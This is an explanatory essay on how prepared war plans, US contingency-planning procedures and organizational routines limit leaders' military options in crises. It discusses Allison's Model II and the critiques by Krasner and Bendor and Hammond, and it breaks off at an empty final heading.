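# How military plans and standard procedures constrain civilian options in crises

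## How a military plan becomes an option on a leader's desk

On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II, hoping that Britain would keep France out of the war, told Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and that his staff had only one plan ready, which sent most of them west.

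In a crisis, a head of government usually chooses from the military operations the staffs can offer at that moment rather than designing one. The staffs can mostly offer what they prepared earlier, often for a different situation. Historians, political scientists and officers have argued about how far that preparation limits political leaders' choices, citing the mobilizations of 1914 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The same question applies to crises that no government has yet faced, such as a rival being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people).

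### The basic terms

Suppose fighting breaks out in a foreign capital where several thousand of a country's citizens live, and their government wants to evacuate them. The military headquarters for the region probably has a plan on file that lists the ships and marines it would send, the helicopter landing sites and where the evacuees would go next. A war plan is a plan like this one for using forces in a foreseen situation, with units, movements and timing worked out to some level of detail. The term applies even when the situation falls short of war.

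The marines and aircrews who carry it out rely on standard operating procedures, which are fixed routines for doing a recurring task without fresh decisions from above. There are routines for searching baggage, listing passengers, and deciding how many people may board one aircraft. The force's repertoire is the set of all routines and plans it can carry out with its present training and equipment. If no crew has practised landing on a roof at night, a night landing on the embassy roof is outside the repertoire, even if it looks sensible from home.

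An option is a course of action that staffs present to a leader as something he or she can order now. Suppose a prime minister considering an evacuation is given three: fly people out of the airport under guard, lift them from the embassy by helicopter, or move a ship closer and wait. The menu, meaning the set of options put before the leader, is smaller than the set of things the government could in principle do. A neighbouring state might well open its border to a convoy of buses if somebody called its foreign minister, but nobody will brief the prime minister on that idea if no staff has worked on it.

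Large organizations exist to give predictable results whoever is on duty, and they use routines to do so. In *The Fog of Organizations*, a War on the Rocks review of the best-known book on the Cuban crisis, retired US Marine Peter Munson borrows the book's example that an airline has failed if passengers need to know the pilot's name to judge whether a flight is safe. Routines cause trouble when a problem falls outside the conditions the organization wrote them for.

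### Why armed forces plan ahead

The sociologist Richard Hamilton, in *War Planning*, dates detailed war plans only to the late nineteenth century. George Washington had no such plan in 1776. He retreated across New Jersey and over the Delaware, saw an opening, and recrossed the river to surprise the Hessians at Trenton. Napoleon did not set out intending to fight at Austerlitz or Jena. Commanders moved their troops around looking for a good place and time to fight. This stopped working once armies, and the weight of their weapons and supplies, had grown enormously.

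A large military movement depends on preparations that take time, and a leader's order can shorten few of them. An armoured brigade going overseas, for example, sends its tanks by sea, so the staff must find ships, rail wagons to reach the port, and a harbour at the far end with deep enough berths. Fuel and ammunition have to be there when the crews arrive. The crews need to have trained for the task, preferably with the allied units they will serve beside. Foreign governments have to grant landing rights, overflight and the use of bases, and some will want to ask their parliaments. If the staff begin this work only when the crisis starts, they will finish weeks or months later.

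Hamilton prefers the word "planning", for a process that never stops and is often disorderly, and warns against picturing a finished document that leaders take from a drawer and obey. The French army went to war in 1914 on its Plan XVII, and the Russian army on a modified version of its Mobilization Schedule 19A. The numbering suggests that staffs often started again. Yet Hamilton also notes that five of the six major European powers began the war along the main lines of their plans. Frequent revision did not prevent this, because a staff can rewrite its plan every year and still have only one ready when war begins.

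### From civilian guidance to a finished plan

The United States keeps its war plans secret but publishes much of the procedure for making them. Most of what follows concerns contingency plans, which are plans for crises that may never happen. (Campaign plans, which pass through a similar review, cover what commands do from day to day.)

By law, the procedure begins with civilians. Section 113 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense, at least every two years, to issue written guidance on preparing and reviewing contingency plans. The President must approve the guidance, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer, advises the Secretary on it. Congress first imposed a duty of this kind in the Goldwater–Nichols Act of 1986.

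The guidance has to cover the policy objectives that the forces should plan to achieve, the relative priority of the plans, the forces available for them, and the assumptions that planners should make, including the role of foreign partners. If the guidance tells planners to count on an ally's airfields, every timetable based on it depends on that ally's consent. Planning staffs are small and cannot work out every contingency in full, so civilians who rank one crisis low are also deciding, perhaps without much thought, that a future president will find little prepared for it.

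The under secretary of defense for policy, a civilian appointee, drafts this guidance under the Department of Defense's *Plan Review and Approval Process* (2020), the instruction that governs civilian review. The under secretary can also send the commands extra guidance when time is short.

The chairman then turns guidance into tasks. The U.S. Code's *Chairman* section makes him responsible for strategic and contingency planning, subject to the authority of the President and the Secretary. He assigns this work mainly through the classified Joint Strategic Campaign Plan, which specifies what plans each combatant command must write and in how much detail. The combatant commands, which write most US war plans, are headquarters responsible for a region, such as Europe, or a function, such as transport.

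A planning team inside the command follows the sequence in Joint Publication 5-0, the Joint Chiefs' doctrine manual on planning. The team works out what the guidance requires of the command, then sketches several courses of action, or ways of doing the job. It tests each one against the enemy's likely moves, compares them and recommends one to the commander. After the commander and the Pentagon have accepted a concept, the team fills in the detail. The 2020 edition of the manual distinguishes four levels of detail.

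| Level | Product | What it holds | What remains to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commander's estimate | Several courses of action in outline, with a recommendation | Nearly all the detailed work |
| 2 | Base plan | The concept of the operation, major forces, concepts of support and an expected timeline | Most annexes (intelligence, logistics and so on) |
| 3 | Concept plan | A full plan in abbreviated form, with the main annexes and sometimes a deployment schedule | Considerable expansion before execution |
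| 4 | Operation plan | The complete concept, all relevant annexes and a deployment schedule | Adjustment to the crisis that actually occurs |

The deployment schedule, which the Pentagon calls time-phased force and deployment data, is the most laborious part. It lists the units, where each one starts, how it travels and the day it must arrive. It is the closest modern counterpart to the railway timetables of 1914. A later edition of the manual may have changed the four levels, but this is hard to tell from outside because the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library* shows its full list of doctrine only to holders of a Defense Department access card.

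### Where civilians can change a plan

Pentagon civilians rejoin the process while the command is still drafting the plan. The 2020 instruction sets out three reviews for a typical contingency plan. At each review, the plan goes to a deputy assistant secretary and the under secretary before it reaches the Secretary.

Mission analysis is the first of the three reviews and takes place before the command has chosen an approach. Officers and civilians try to agree on what the problem is, what the adversary will probably do, what planners may assume and what would count as success. The Secretary, acting through the under secretary, can tell the command to develop additional options. Only this review's description explicitly includes that power, and adding options takes the least work at this stage.

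At concept approval, the command presents a proposed course of action with its tasks, timeline, forces and risks. The Secretary has to judge whether the assumptions are reasonable and whether the operation would solve the strategic problem if it worked, and he can add guidance. The command also has to describe the courses of action it considered, so civilians can ask why it rejected one of them.

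Plan approval comes last. The under secretary can recommend that the Secretary approve the plan as it stands, approve it on condition of specified changes, or have the command incorporate new guidance and resubmit it. Reviewers consider escalation, whether transport would hold up under attack, whether the command is ready to execute the plan, and whether it conflicts with other plans. By this stage, though, the staff may have built a deployment schedule around one concept, so a civilian who objects to that concept would be asking them to redo most of the work.

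Civilians' influence over a plan depends heavily on whether they can debate its substance. The instruction calls for civilian officials to analyze the plan independently and requires the commands to give them the supporting data. It also requires the chairman to give the Secretary his own assessment of the military risk and a recommendation on approval. A Secretary who doubts a command's figures can therefore consult at least two other sources, although they rely largely on the command's data.

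The President approves the guidance at the beginning, and reviewers check that the plan identifies the decisions he would have to make during its execution, but the Secretary approves the plan itself. A president can therefore see a plan for the first time in the middle of a crisis, which may not be the crisis its drafters had in mind.

Diplomats may be even further removed from the plans. The Department of Defense restricts plans to people with a "mission-critical role" in producing, approving or executing them, and the under secretary oversees any release to other departments on a need-to-know basis. This secrecy is reasonable, since a plan is worth little once an adversary has it, but it has long caused problems. Hamilton describes how in Italy in 1914 secrecy, together with the death of a key decision-maker, left two groups of leaders moving to carry out different plans.

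After a plan is approved, the command keeps preparing to execute it, and its commander must tell the Secretary in writing if new conditions sharply raise the risk or undermine the plan's feasibility. Approval does not mean that anybody intends to use the plan. The instruction describes the aim as a plan complete enough for the department to "generate military options" from it when a crisis comes. The department must still produce those options before a leader has something to order.

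### The faster procedure in a crisis

When a crisis begins, the combatant command reports what has happened and how it assesses the situation. If the President or the Secretary of Defense wants military options, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sends the commander a warning order, which sets out the objective, the known limits and a deadline for courses of action. The commander's staff first reviews its existing plans. It updates a plan that fits, adapts one that partly fits, or starts from scratch if none fits. Munson cites the 2003 Iraq war as an example of adaptation, in which planners worked from an existing, partly formed plan.

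The commander replies with an estimate that sets out the courses of action, their risks and a recommendation. The chairman adds his own advice and presents both to the Secretary and the President, usually at a National Security Council meeting. At this point a plan, or part of one, becomes an option. The leaders can pick a course, alter it or ask for others. The commander then receives an alert order with the approved course, so that detailed planning can go ahead while units get ready. An execute order, authorized by the President or the Secretary, starts the operation. Doctrine allows staffs to combine these stages or skip some of them.

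Commands also include smaller moves in their plans for the early days of a crisis, which doctrine calls flexible deterrent options. A carrier group might sail closer or bombers might fly to a forward base, perhaps alongside diplomatic and economic steps by other departments. A president can order these moves before the large deployment begins, but they too come from a repertoire prepared in advance.

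Civilians can influence a military option in much the same ways as in peacetime, but they lack time. They can shape the objective and the limits in the warning order, reject or amend what comes back, and withhold the execute order. Build time is the interval between a leader's request for an option and the moment when forces can carry it out. The decision window is the time in which the leader must act before the chance is lost or the situation has changed. If the build time is longer than the decision window, the leader cannot have that option. A full operation plan shortens the build time a great deal, because the staff has already matched units to ships and ports, but only if the crisis resembles the one the staff planned for. A Secretary who dislikes a concept in peacetime can send it back and wait some months, but the same objection in a crisis uses up the decision window.

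Accounts of crises differ over how much real choice military plans leave to leaders. In one view, which the political scientist Graham Allison built into a model of government action, leaders can order only what organizations have already prepared to do, so existing plans and routines largely fix the choices. In a second view, plans follow policy, because politicians set the aims and can change or discard a plan that does not serve those aims. In a third, the people who draft the options steer the decision by selecting and wording them, even when the leader is free to refuse them all.

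## The view that prepared plans limit what leaders can choose

Presidents and prime ministers usually have legal authority over the armed forces, so it is not obvious why they could not order something new in a crisis. The best-known explanation draws on research into how business firms and public offices make decisions. Allison applied this research to foreign policy in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), a conference paper condensed from his Harvard doctoral thesis, and called the result the organizational process model, or Model II. The second edition of the book that followed, *Essence of Decision* (Allison and Zelikow 1999), renames the model "organizational behavior" and traces the work to a Harvard group that began meeting in 1966 to discuss the gap between what officials intend and what governments do.

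### Limited attention and divided problems

Allison acknowledges owing much to the social scientist Herbert Simon, and to Richard Cyert and James March, who published a behavioural theory of the firm in 1963. Simon started from the fact that nobody has the time or attention to list every possible course of action, work out the consequences of each and rank them. People instead decide roughly what would be good enough and take the first course that meets that standard, which Simon called satisficing. For example, a staff officer with one day to find a port for an armoured brigade will stop at the first harbour with deep enough berths, even if a better one lies further along the coast.

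Because one person can attend to only so much, organizations divide a problem among units, and each unit pursues its own targets. In a manufacturing firm, the factory manager wants steady production while the sales manager wants to promise customers whatever they ask for. Firms usually attend to one goal and later to the other rather than reconcile the two. When something goes wrong, people look for a remedy first near the problem and then near their current practice, so the new solution tends to resemble the old one.

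Firms also dislike forecasting, and they reduce the need for it with contracts and agreed budgets. Armed forces can do this with allies and other departments, but much less with an enemy. According to Allison, they deal with the remaining uncertainty by choosing a few standard scenarios to prepare for. The US Air Force's Tactical Air Command, for example, designed its planes and trained its pilots to fight enemy aircraft. It was more likely to have to support ground troops in a limited war such as Vietnam, but this had little effect on the scenario it prepared for.

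### How Model II works

Model II tries to explain organizational outputs, meaning what the members of an organization actually do, rather than decisions at the top. When China entered the Korean War in 1950, privates under lieutenants and captains moved into Korea and fired according to the Chinese army's routines. China's leaders had this option only because the army already had trained and equipped soldiers it could send to North Korea.

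Leaders can start routines but seldom invent them. Allison compares a leader to the quarterback in American football, who calls a play that the team has already practised. The play would fail if each player did what he thought best, or if the quarterback made up a new one on the spot. Allison calls the military equivalents programs, which are clusters of rehearsed standard operating procedures that together produce an action such as fighting an enemy unit. Armed forces have only a few programs for any one kind of activity. Leaders decide which organization runs which program and where, and they can combine programs or adjust them slightly, but they cannot change one substantially during a crisis. Programs matter more when an action is complex and involves many people, so the argument applies more strongly to a mobilization than to a diplomatic note.

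Organizations' own interests also affect what they prepare. John F. Kennedy's first defence budget gave the Air Force about 4 percent more money but a smaller share of total military spending. Civilians in the Pentagon could not understand why the service was so angry. Allison argues that organizations work mainly to avoid a short list of misfortunes, and for the Air Force a falling share was one of these. He thinks an outsider could also have predicted the service's constant search for new manned bombers, because its officers owed their careers to flying.

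Allison argues that what an organization did just before best explains what it is doing now, and that what it is doing now best predicts what it will do next. His example comes from Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor. By 7 December 1941 Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, had received a war warning, news of an unusual change in Japanese codes, and a report that the local Japanese consul was burning papers. Yet the navy did the same things on 7 December as on the 6th, and almost the same as on the 5th. Anyone who assumed that a competent government was acting on this information would have expected to find the fleet at sea, patrol aircraft in the air and the warning centre staffed.

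The Philippines had nine hours' warning before the Japanese attacked. General Douglas MacArthur had already ordered the heavy bombers to a safer airfield, but the army had not moved them. It had instead kept reinforcing the island, which it knew how to do.

Both cases fit Model II well, but they were chosen in hindsight and are among the most famous failures in American military history. The warnings also look clearer in a list than they did among hundreds of other reports. The cases show that a routine can continue despite an alarm, but they give little idea of how often this happens.

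Organizations do learn, mostly by adapting existing routines to new cases. In March 1940 General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, asked for a branch that would evaluate intelligence. The intelligence division expanded, but it assigned the new people to its existing work against espionage and subversion, which was still almost its only concern at the end of 1941. Sharp change usually follows an undeniable failure, when outsiders demand change, insiders resist it less and new people take over important posts. It can also come when leaders who want change have extra money to spend on it, or after several years of tight budgets. Neither gradual nor sharp change is much help to a leader who must act within a week.

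Allison describes these patterns as tendencies that hold "more or less", and compares them to the early generalization that solids expand when heated, which is true of only some solids. But in 1968 he drew a bolder conclusion, that once an analyst understands how organizations have arranged a situation, the leaders' formal choice is "almost always anti-climactic". A year later he changed "almost always" to "frequently".

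Allison and Zelikow revised Model II to emphasize that organizations first expand what a government can do and only then constrain it. A president needs a navy to impose a blockade, but the navy's ships, training and doctrine make some kinds of blockade much easier to carry out than others.

Allison contrasts Model II with two other models. An analyst using the rational actor model (Model I) treats a government as a single person choosing the best means to its goals, and explains an action by finding the goal it served. In the governmental politics model (Model III, which he first called bureaucratic politics), an action results from bargaining among officials with different jobs and unequal power, and often nobody intended it. He asks the reader to imagine watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. Most people would assume that one player with a strategy was making them.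 After several games, an observer might suspect that separate organizations were moving the pieces by fixed routines, or that a group of players was haggling over every move.

### Limits on options, information and execution

Prepared plans and routines can limit a leader by restricting which options exist, what information reaches the leader, and how people carry out an order. Evidence of one of these limits does not show that the others are present.

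When people say that plans constrain leaders, most mean that plans limit the available options. Allison writes that existing men, equipment and routines "exhaust the range of buttons" that leaders can push, whether or not the leaders realize it. His example is Tsar Nicholas II, who he says could choose only full mobilization or none in 1914. A government can add options by spending money and staff time on more plans, but it has to do so before the crisis.

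The information leaders receive can limit their choices even when many plans are ready. Leaders learn of a crisis from the same organizations that will have to deal with it. At every level someone has to discard most of the reports for lack of time, and Allison notes that the people who select what their boss sees rarely see the boss's problem. An important report that arrives late leaves less time to act. Leaders also depend on these organizations to say what is feasible, and may hear that something is impossible when nobody has studied it carefully, as Allison argues happened with a limited air strike on Cuba in 1962. An independent estimate might correct such a mistake where more plans would not, which is one reason the Pentagon's rules call for civilians to analyze plans themselves.

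Even after a leader has chosen, organizations can limit how the choice is carried out. MacArthur gave a sensible order about his bombers, but it made no difference. Allison expects each organization to do its part of a job in the way it knows, and to resist a task that conflicts with its own goals. He doubts that several organizations can act together with much precision. Franklin Roosevelt complained that changing the navy was like punching a feather bed, which was the same afterwards however long he punched it. Faulty execution is especially dangerous in a confrontation between states because the other side sees what the forces do and has to guess at the order behind it. If a prime minister sends two frigates to a disputed coast as a mild signal, but navy routine requires a submarine and a tanker to go with them, the neighbour's admirals may report that a task force is preparing to attack.

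### How a rigid routine could cause a war

*Organizational Routines and the Causes of War*, by the political scientist Jack Levy (1986), is the usual reference for the argument that a routine nobody can change in time may help cause a war that leaders would have preferred to avoid.

Suppose a government wants to warn a rival by calling up a few divisions, but its army can mobilize only as a whole. The government must either do nothing or make a far greater threat than it intended. If it mobilizes, the rival's generals, whose own plan depends on being ready first, tell their government that it will lose territory for every day it waits. The rival mobilizes too, leaving diplomats three days to negotiate instead of the three weeks they expected. Each government believes it has acted defensively. If one of the war plans also begins with an attack across a border, mobilizing under that plan almost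 amounts to deciding to go to war.

Showing that a plan kept leaders from avoiding war takes more than showing that the plan was rigid. The leaders must have wanted something other than what the plan provided, since a government that wants a general war is not constrained by having only a plan for one. It must also have been impossible to change the plan in the time available. Officers may call a change impossible because it would be risky or unwelcome, and leaders may believe them without asking how long it would take. The alternative must also have had a reasonable chance of keeping the peace, which depends on how the rival would have responded. If politicians had chosen an alliance or a strategy years earlier that left room for only one plan, the plan contributed to the war, but much of the responsibility lies with their policy.

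Applying these conditions to the Kaiser's exchange with Moltke on 1 August 1914 gives an incomplete answer. The Kaiser plainly wanted something other than the plan, but that does not show whether the general staff could have sent the army east, or whether France and Britain would have stayed out of the war if it had.

### Testing whether an option is available

The limit on options is easier to check than the other two because it depends largely on time. An option is available if a plan already exists for roughly this situation and the forces it names are ready. It is also available if the military can prepare it between the leader's request and the deadline for a decision.

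Build time is usually less than the total time for all the work, because some jobs can be done at the same time. If a staff needs four days to write orders and ships need six days to sail to the area, the build time is six days if both happen at once, or ten if the ships cannot leave until they have the orders.

This case and its numbers are invented. A hostile navy starts laying mines across a strait and will have closed it to shipping in 14 days. The reports take 4 days to reach the cabinet, which leaves ministers 10 days to decide. They would like to stop the minelaying without killing anyone.

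| Course of action | What the navy already has | Work still to do | Build time | Available in a 10-day window? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb the minelayers' port | A finished plan and crews standing by | None | On the shelf | Yes |
| Sweep the mines and escort tankers | A plan for a different strait | 3 days to rewrite the plan, then 6 to sail there | 9 days | Yes, if ministers ask within a day |
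| Board and seize the minelayers | No plan and no trained teams | 5 days to plan, 14 to train, then 2 to sail there | 21 days | No |

Boarding would suit the ministers best, but it is not available. If they spend two days discussing the problem before they ask for anything, only 8 days remain, which rules out minesweeping too. The only military option left is to bomb the port. A historian who looked only at the outcome and inferred the goal from the action, as in Model I, might conclude that the cabinet had wanted to punish its enemy.

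A longer window or a shorter build time could give the ministers more options. If a mediator persuaded the other side to stop laying mines for 12 days, the window would grow to 22 days and the navy could just manage the boarding. If the navy had written a boarding plan and trained the teams the year before, the build time would be only the 2 days of sailing. Faster reporting would help less. If the news had arrived on the first day, the window would have been 13 days, which is enough for a short debate about minesweeping but far too little for boarding.

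Passing the test does not mean that ministers will get what they want. If the escorts have a standing rule to fire on any boat that comes within two kilometres, the peaceful option could still end in shooting, and the ministers may not know about the rule. Ministers also depend on the navy for the build times in the table. A staff that dislikes boarding may quote 21 days for something it could do in 12, although even 12 would be too long here. The adversary largely determines how long the decision window lasts, so a leader can only estimate it at the time. Historians are better placed on both counts, because they can often find out later how long similar jobs took and when the chance actually passed.

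### What would count against the view

A president may ask for an option that no staff has planned and still get it in time. One such case would not refute the view, because the test allows for new options that staffs can prepare before leaders must decide. Many such cases would be a serious problem for the view, because they would suggest that staffs can usually prepare what leaders ask for in the time a crisis gives them, and that existing plans matter much less than Model II implies.

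To test for limits on information, researchers can look for leaders who caught a wrong estimate from their staffs early enough to act on it. To test for limits on execution, they can look for units that carried out an unwelcome and unfamiliar order as the leader intended. Compliance with a convenient order is not evidence either way.

The limits might also exist without affecting the outcome. Minutes or diaries may indicate that leaders would have chosen the same course even with many more options. Or the archives may show that politicians had the plans rewritten whenever their policy changed, in which case the existing plans reflected what earlier leaders wanted. Either finding would make the routines much less important as an explanation, though it would not mean that they were flexible.

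It is harder to say what Model II rules out. Allison expects an organization's new activities to be marginal adaptations of its old ones, but he gives no measure of "marginal". Almost any improvisation uses existing ships and trained crews, so a determined defender of the model could call it a variation on a known routine. Bendor and Hammond (1992) conclude in *Rethinking Allison's Models* that all three models need substantial reformulation. Bernstein finds in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the 1999 edition left some of the conceptual problems unresolved.

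One way to avoid this difficulty is to use documents written before the leader decided. If a staff told the leader in writing that an action was impossible or would take a month, and then carried it out in a week, the option was available to the leader, even if someone later describes the action as a variation on an old routine.

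## The view that leaders decide and plans follow policy

Politicians set the aims that war plans serve, appoint the people who run the armed forces, and pay for everything the forces can do. Critics of Model II therefore argue that when a leader finds only poor options in a crisis, this is usually the result of political choices, some of them his own. They mostly accept that routines exist and that nobody can change them quickly, but they dispute how much routines explain and whether the leader could have had better options by asking for them.

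### A president's power over the organizations

In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), published a year after the first edition of *Essence of Decision*, the political scientist Stephen Krasner attacked Allison's approach. He called the picture of a president trapped by his own government "misleading, dangerous, and compelling".

It is misleading, in his view, because presidents create much of the environment they work in. They choose department heads, who share their outlook more than a random group of candidates would, and can dismiss them. They also decide whom to listen to. In 1962 John F. Kennedy relied heavily on his brother Robert, whose post as attorney general gave him no claim to a role in the Cuban crisis. Presidents also influence budgets and can move a task to another agency or create a new one for it. Officials, moreover, do not simply speak for their departments. In 1966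 and 1967 the Secretary of Defense argued for diplomacy over Vietnam while the Secretary of State defended the military's prerogatives.

Krasner also argues that a president who cares about an issue can compel the departments to produce alternatives, ask several of them for competing proposals, or think of an option himself from his knowledge of history. Richard Nixon built up a staff under his national security adviser whose only bureaucratic interest was keeping the president's confidence. A president can also choose which agency carries out a decision, and can have a program broken up and its routines recombined. On this account, departments make policy by themselves mainly when the president is not paying attention. Bendor and Hammond cite some support from a 1975 study by Wilfrid Kohl, who compared several models of how presidents deal with subordinates. Kohl found that bureaucratic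 politics flourished largely when the president and his aides took little interest in an issue or had no clear preference.

Krasner worries that Model II excuses leaders. If the bureaucracy determines what a government does, voters have no reason to punish a president for it or to expect better from a successor. He objects to Arthur Schlesinger's description of Vietnam as a war "which no President ... desired or intended", because he thinks the beliefs of Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson had far more to do with it than any routine. He adds that leaders may prefer to be thought "ineffectual rather than evil".

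This is a good reason to be suspicious when a politician blames the staff, but it doesn't show that the staff could have done anything else. A president who ignored the subject for three years may be to blame for the lack of an option, but he still won't have that option when he needs it.

Krasner's best evidence against routines is sudden change. If what an organization did yesterday predicts what it will do today, nobody should have expected Nixon to visit China, or to freeze wages and prices and stop exchanging dollars for gold in 1971. But neither decision required thousands of people to do something unfamiliar together. The crew of the presidential aircraft, for example, could fly to Beijing much as they flew anywhere else. Allison expected routines to matter most where an action is complex and involves many people, so a defender of Model II would want to see a leader redirect an army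 as abruptly as Nixon changed these policies.

Krasner also argues that the departments' independence depends on how much attention the president gives them, which depends in turn on what he values. The problem is that if the president gets what he wants, that shows his control, and if he does not, perhaps he did not care enough. Without separate evidence of how much he cared, no case could count against the argument. Krasner also says little about Simon's point that attention is scarce even for people who care a great deal. A president can study one contingency plan closely, but not all of them, and he does not know which one he will need.

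Krasner concedes that when time is short, a president may have to accept options that he could have had changed at leisure. He also finds Allison more convincing on how organizations carry out decisions than on how leaders make them, since Kennedy gave the Cuban blockade almost all his time and still had great difficulty controlling it. Neither concession affects his argument about Vietnam, which went on for years, but together they accept much of the case for Model II in a two-week crisis.

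### Simple routines and complicated results

Bendor and Hammond examine the logic of Allison's model before they discuss presidents. Allison reasons that because people with limited attention use simple rules, organizations made up of such people behave in simple and predictable ways. Bendor and Hammond call this conclusion "almost surely wrong" and give six ways simple rules can produce complicated behaviour.

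The most common reason an organization's past actions may not predict its next ones is that it applies the same rules in different circumstances. A disaster relief agency may work entirely by routine, but its last operation is a poor guide to its next because nobody knows where the next flood will be.

A rule can also use each result to produce the next. Suppose an organization sets a level between 0 and 1 each year by multiplying 3.7 by last year's level and then by one minus last year's level. Starting from 0.4, the level goes to 0.888, then 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913. The rule is short and involves no chance, but someone who saw only the results would probably think they were random.

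Their third case is an official who learns from experience. He has two methods, which succeed with probabilities *p* and *q*. He becomes more inclined to repeat a method after it succeeds and less inclined after it fails. Unlike someone who could calculate perfectly, he never settles on the better method for good. In the long run he uses the first method a share of the time equal to (1 − *q*) / [(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)]. If the methods work 80 and 60 percent of the time, he uses the better one two-thirds of the time.

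The fourth way is to combine routines. Allison uses chess to illustrate constraint, which Bendor and Hammond find odd, because chess has only six kinds of piece and a few rules, yet no one will ever exhaust its possibilities. Even a small fleet has many options. If each of five ships can carry out any one of six routines, there are 6⁵, or 7,776, ways to assign them, without counting the choices of where to send the ships and in what order.

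Rules can also create other rules. A defence ministry may follow a very simple rule, such as spending a tenth of its budget on research every year, but each new weapon that results comes with its own procedures. Finally, an organization may have so many rules that several apply at once. Judges are supposed to follow precedent, but a lawyer who knows every precedent may still not know which one the judge will choose.

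Bendor and Hammond show that Allison's conclusion does not follow from his premise, though they say they are not claiming that any real agency works by these particular rules. His advice to expect tomorrow's behaviour to look like today's is therefore an empirical claim, probably true of some organizations and false of others.

A leader in a crisis may still be unable to direct behaviour that is hard to predict. The numbers in the second example vary unpredictably, but nobody controls how they change. Of the six mechanisms, combination helps a leader most, but it has limits. A chess player cannot move a rook diagonally, however many positions are possible. Likewise, a navy that has crews for bombing and crews for minesweeping cannot combine them into a trained boarding party.

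Routines can also combine to cause harm that nobody intended. Allison and Zelikow added several such cases to the 1999 edition. In April 1994 two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters in clear skies over northern Iraq, killing 26 people, although a radar aircraft was there to control the flights. The army had never received the right identification code, nobody had told the fighter pilots about the helicopters' mission, and the two kinds of aircraft were using different radio frequencies. Scott Snook, who studied the shooting in detail, found that people had behaved normally at every step. Simple routines had produced complex behaviour, as Bendor and Hammond would expect, but in this case the behaviour was harmful.

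### What routines make possible

Bendor and Hammond's stronger objection is that Allison too readily assumes organizations share the limits of one person's mind, when organizations exist largely to get around those limits. Officers who divide a problem among themselves can work on all its parts at once, and each can become expert in a narrow subject and stop relying on rules of thumb.

An organization can also be more reliable than any of its parts. While developing the Polaris missile, the US Navy had several teams work separately on the same key component. If each of *n* teams has a probability *p* of finishing on time, and their failures are independent, the probability that at least one finishes on time is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A government could develop its options the same way. Three planning teams that each have a 40 percent chance of finding a workable plan before the deadline have a 78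 percent chance between them. This gain depends on the teams failing independently, and it disappears if all three rely on the same mistaken report about a harbour.

Mixing professions can produce new ideas without anyone having to be especially imaginative. When environmental analysts joined the US Army Corps of Engineers, they asked questions about dams and waterways that were standard in their own field but unfamiliar to the engineers. A leader who wants more options may get them by changing who is on the planning team.

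Simon had a much more favourable view of routine than Allison did. A battalion or a fire company drills its responses so that people can give their attention to whatever is new. Bendor and Hammond think Simon was impressed by organizations because he compared them with a single person of limited ability, while Allison found them clumsy because he compared them, perhaps without meaning to, with an ideal decision-maker who sees every option. They ask how well Kennedy could have found the missiles in Cuba or run a blockade if everyone involved had needed to invent the procedures on the spot.

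Allison and Zelikow accepted much of this. They write in their preface that some early critics "made good points that have stood the test of time". They use Adam Smith's pin factory to show what organizations add. Ten men there made 48,000 pins a day, while one untrained man working alone might make only one. They also compare an organization's repertoire to that of a Chinese restaurant, whose recipes and equipment let customers order dishes they could not otherwise have had, but not a pizza.

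They also took from later work by March and Simon a distinction between two ways of deciding what to do. A person can ask what would follow from each possible action, or he can recognize the situation as one of a familiar kind and apply the rule for that kind. Most people in a large organization usually decide the second way. This is sensible when the situation really is familiar, but it causes trouble when the situation only looks familiar, and the people applying the rule may be the last to notice the difference.

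The revision kept the central claim that leaders have a limited range of buttons to push. In a new passage on innovation, Allison and Zelikow say that leaders who try to create a capacity from nothing should expect it to help in a future crisis rather than the present one. Krasner could agree. Both sides accept that over several years politicians can have nearly any repertoire they are willing to pay for, but they disagree about how much choice politicians have within weeks.

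Bendor and Hammond complain that nobody can tell whether the organizations in Model II share the leader's goals but have trouble coordinating, or have different goals, and the new edition does not really answer this objection. The distinction matters because units that share the leader's aim need time, rehearsal and better communications, while units that do not may need an order, a new commander or a rival. Allison describes both conditions as if they were one, and Allison and Zelikow still list an organization's protection of its budget beside its need for drill.

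### When leaders want a rigid plan

A plan may be hard to change because politicians preferred it that way, or did not mind. They may have approved a strategy that left room for only one plan. The historian Marc Trachtenberg similarly argues that statesmen in 1914 understood what mobilization meant and were not trapped by their generals' timetables.

Leaders may also have declined to ask for alternatives. If an American Secretary of Defense lets the mission analysis review pass without asking for more options, he is partly responsible for how few he gets. Politicians who wanted a different set of options have sometimes got one. Allison and Zelikow describe how the British government decided in the mid-1970s to stop relying on the army and martial law in Northern Ireland and put the police in charge. It rebuilt the Royal Ulster Constabulary at great expense, with new routines and a new idea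 of its job.

Or leaders may have wanted to commit themselves. Bendor and Hammond criticize Allison for leaving the other side's countermoves out of his rational actor model, and they use the game of chicken to show what he missed. Two governments each choose whether to back down or press on. The payoffs in their version are below, with the first government's listed first.

| | Second government backs down | Second government presses on |
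|---|---|---|
| First government backs down | 0, 0 | −3, 8 |
| First government presses on | 8, −3 | −10, −10 |

If the first government can convince the second that it is unable to back down, the second does best to give way, since losing 3 is better than losing 10. The first government therefore gains from having fewer options, and a war plan that nobody can stop halfway is useful to the politicians who approved it. The economist Thomas Schelling made the general argument about commitment in 1960. Bendor and Hammond use the game instead to show that outcomes do not follow simply from what each player wants.

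Commitment of this kind works only if the rival knows about it. Governments keep most war plans secret, and a secret plan cannot frighten a rival into backing down, only surprise the government that holds it. So anyone who explains a rigid plan as deliberate commitment ought to be able to show that leaders discussed it that way and took steps to let the other side know. The method also fails badly if both sides use it, because neither can then back down to avoid the worst result.

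The larger difficulty with all three versions is that "leaders" are not one person. The minister who approved the strategy may have left office years before the crisis, and his successor inherits a plan that secrecy may have kept him from reading. Politicians can fairly be said to have chosen the rigidity, but the one now in office cannot remove it within days. The original choice may matter more for deciding who was responsible for a war, but the successor's inability to change the plan matters more for deciding what he could have ordered.

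### Telling the two views apart

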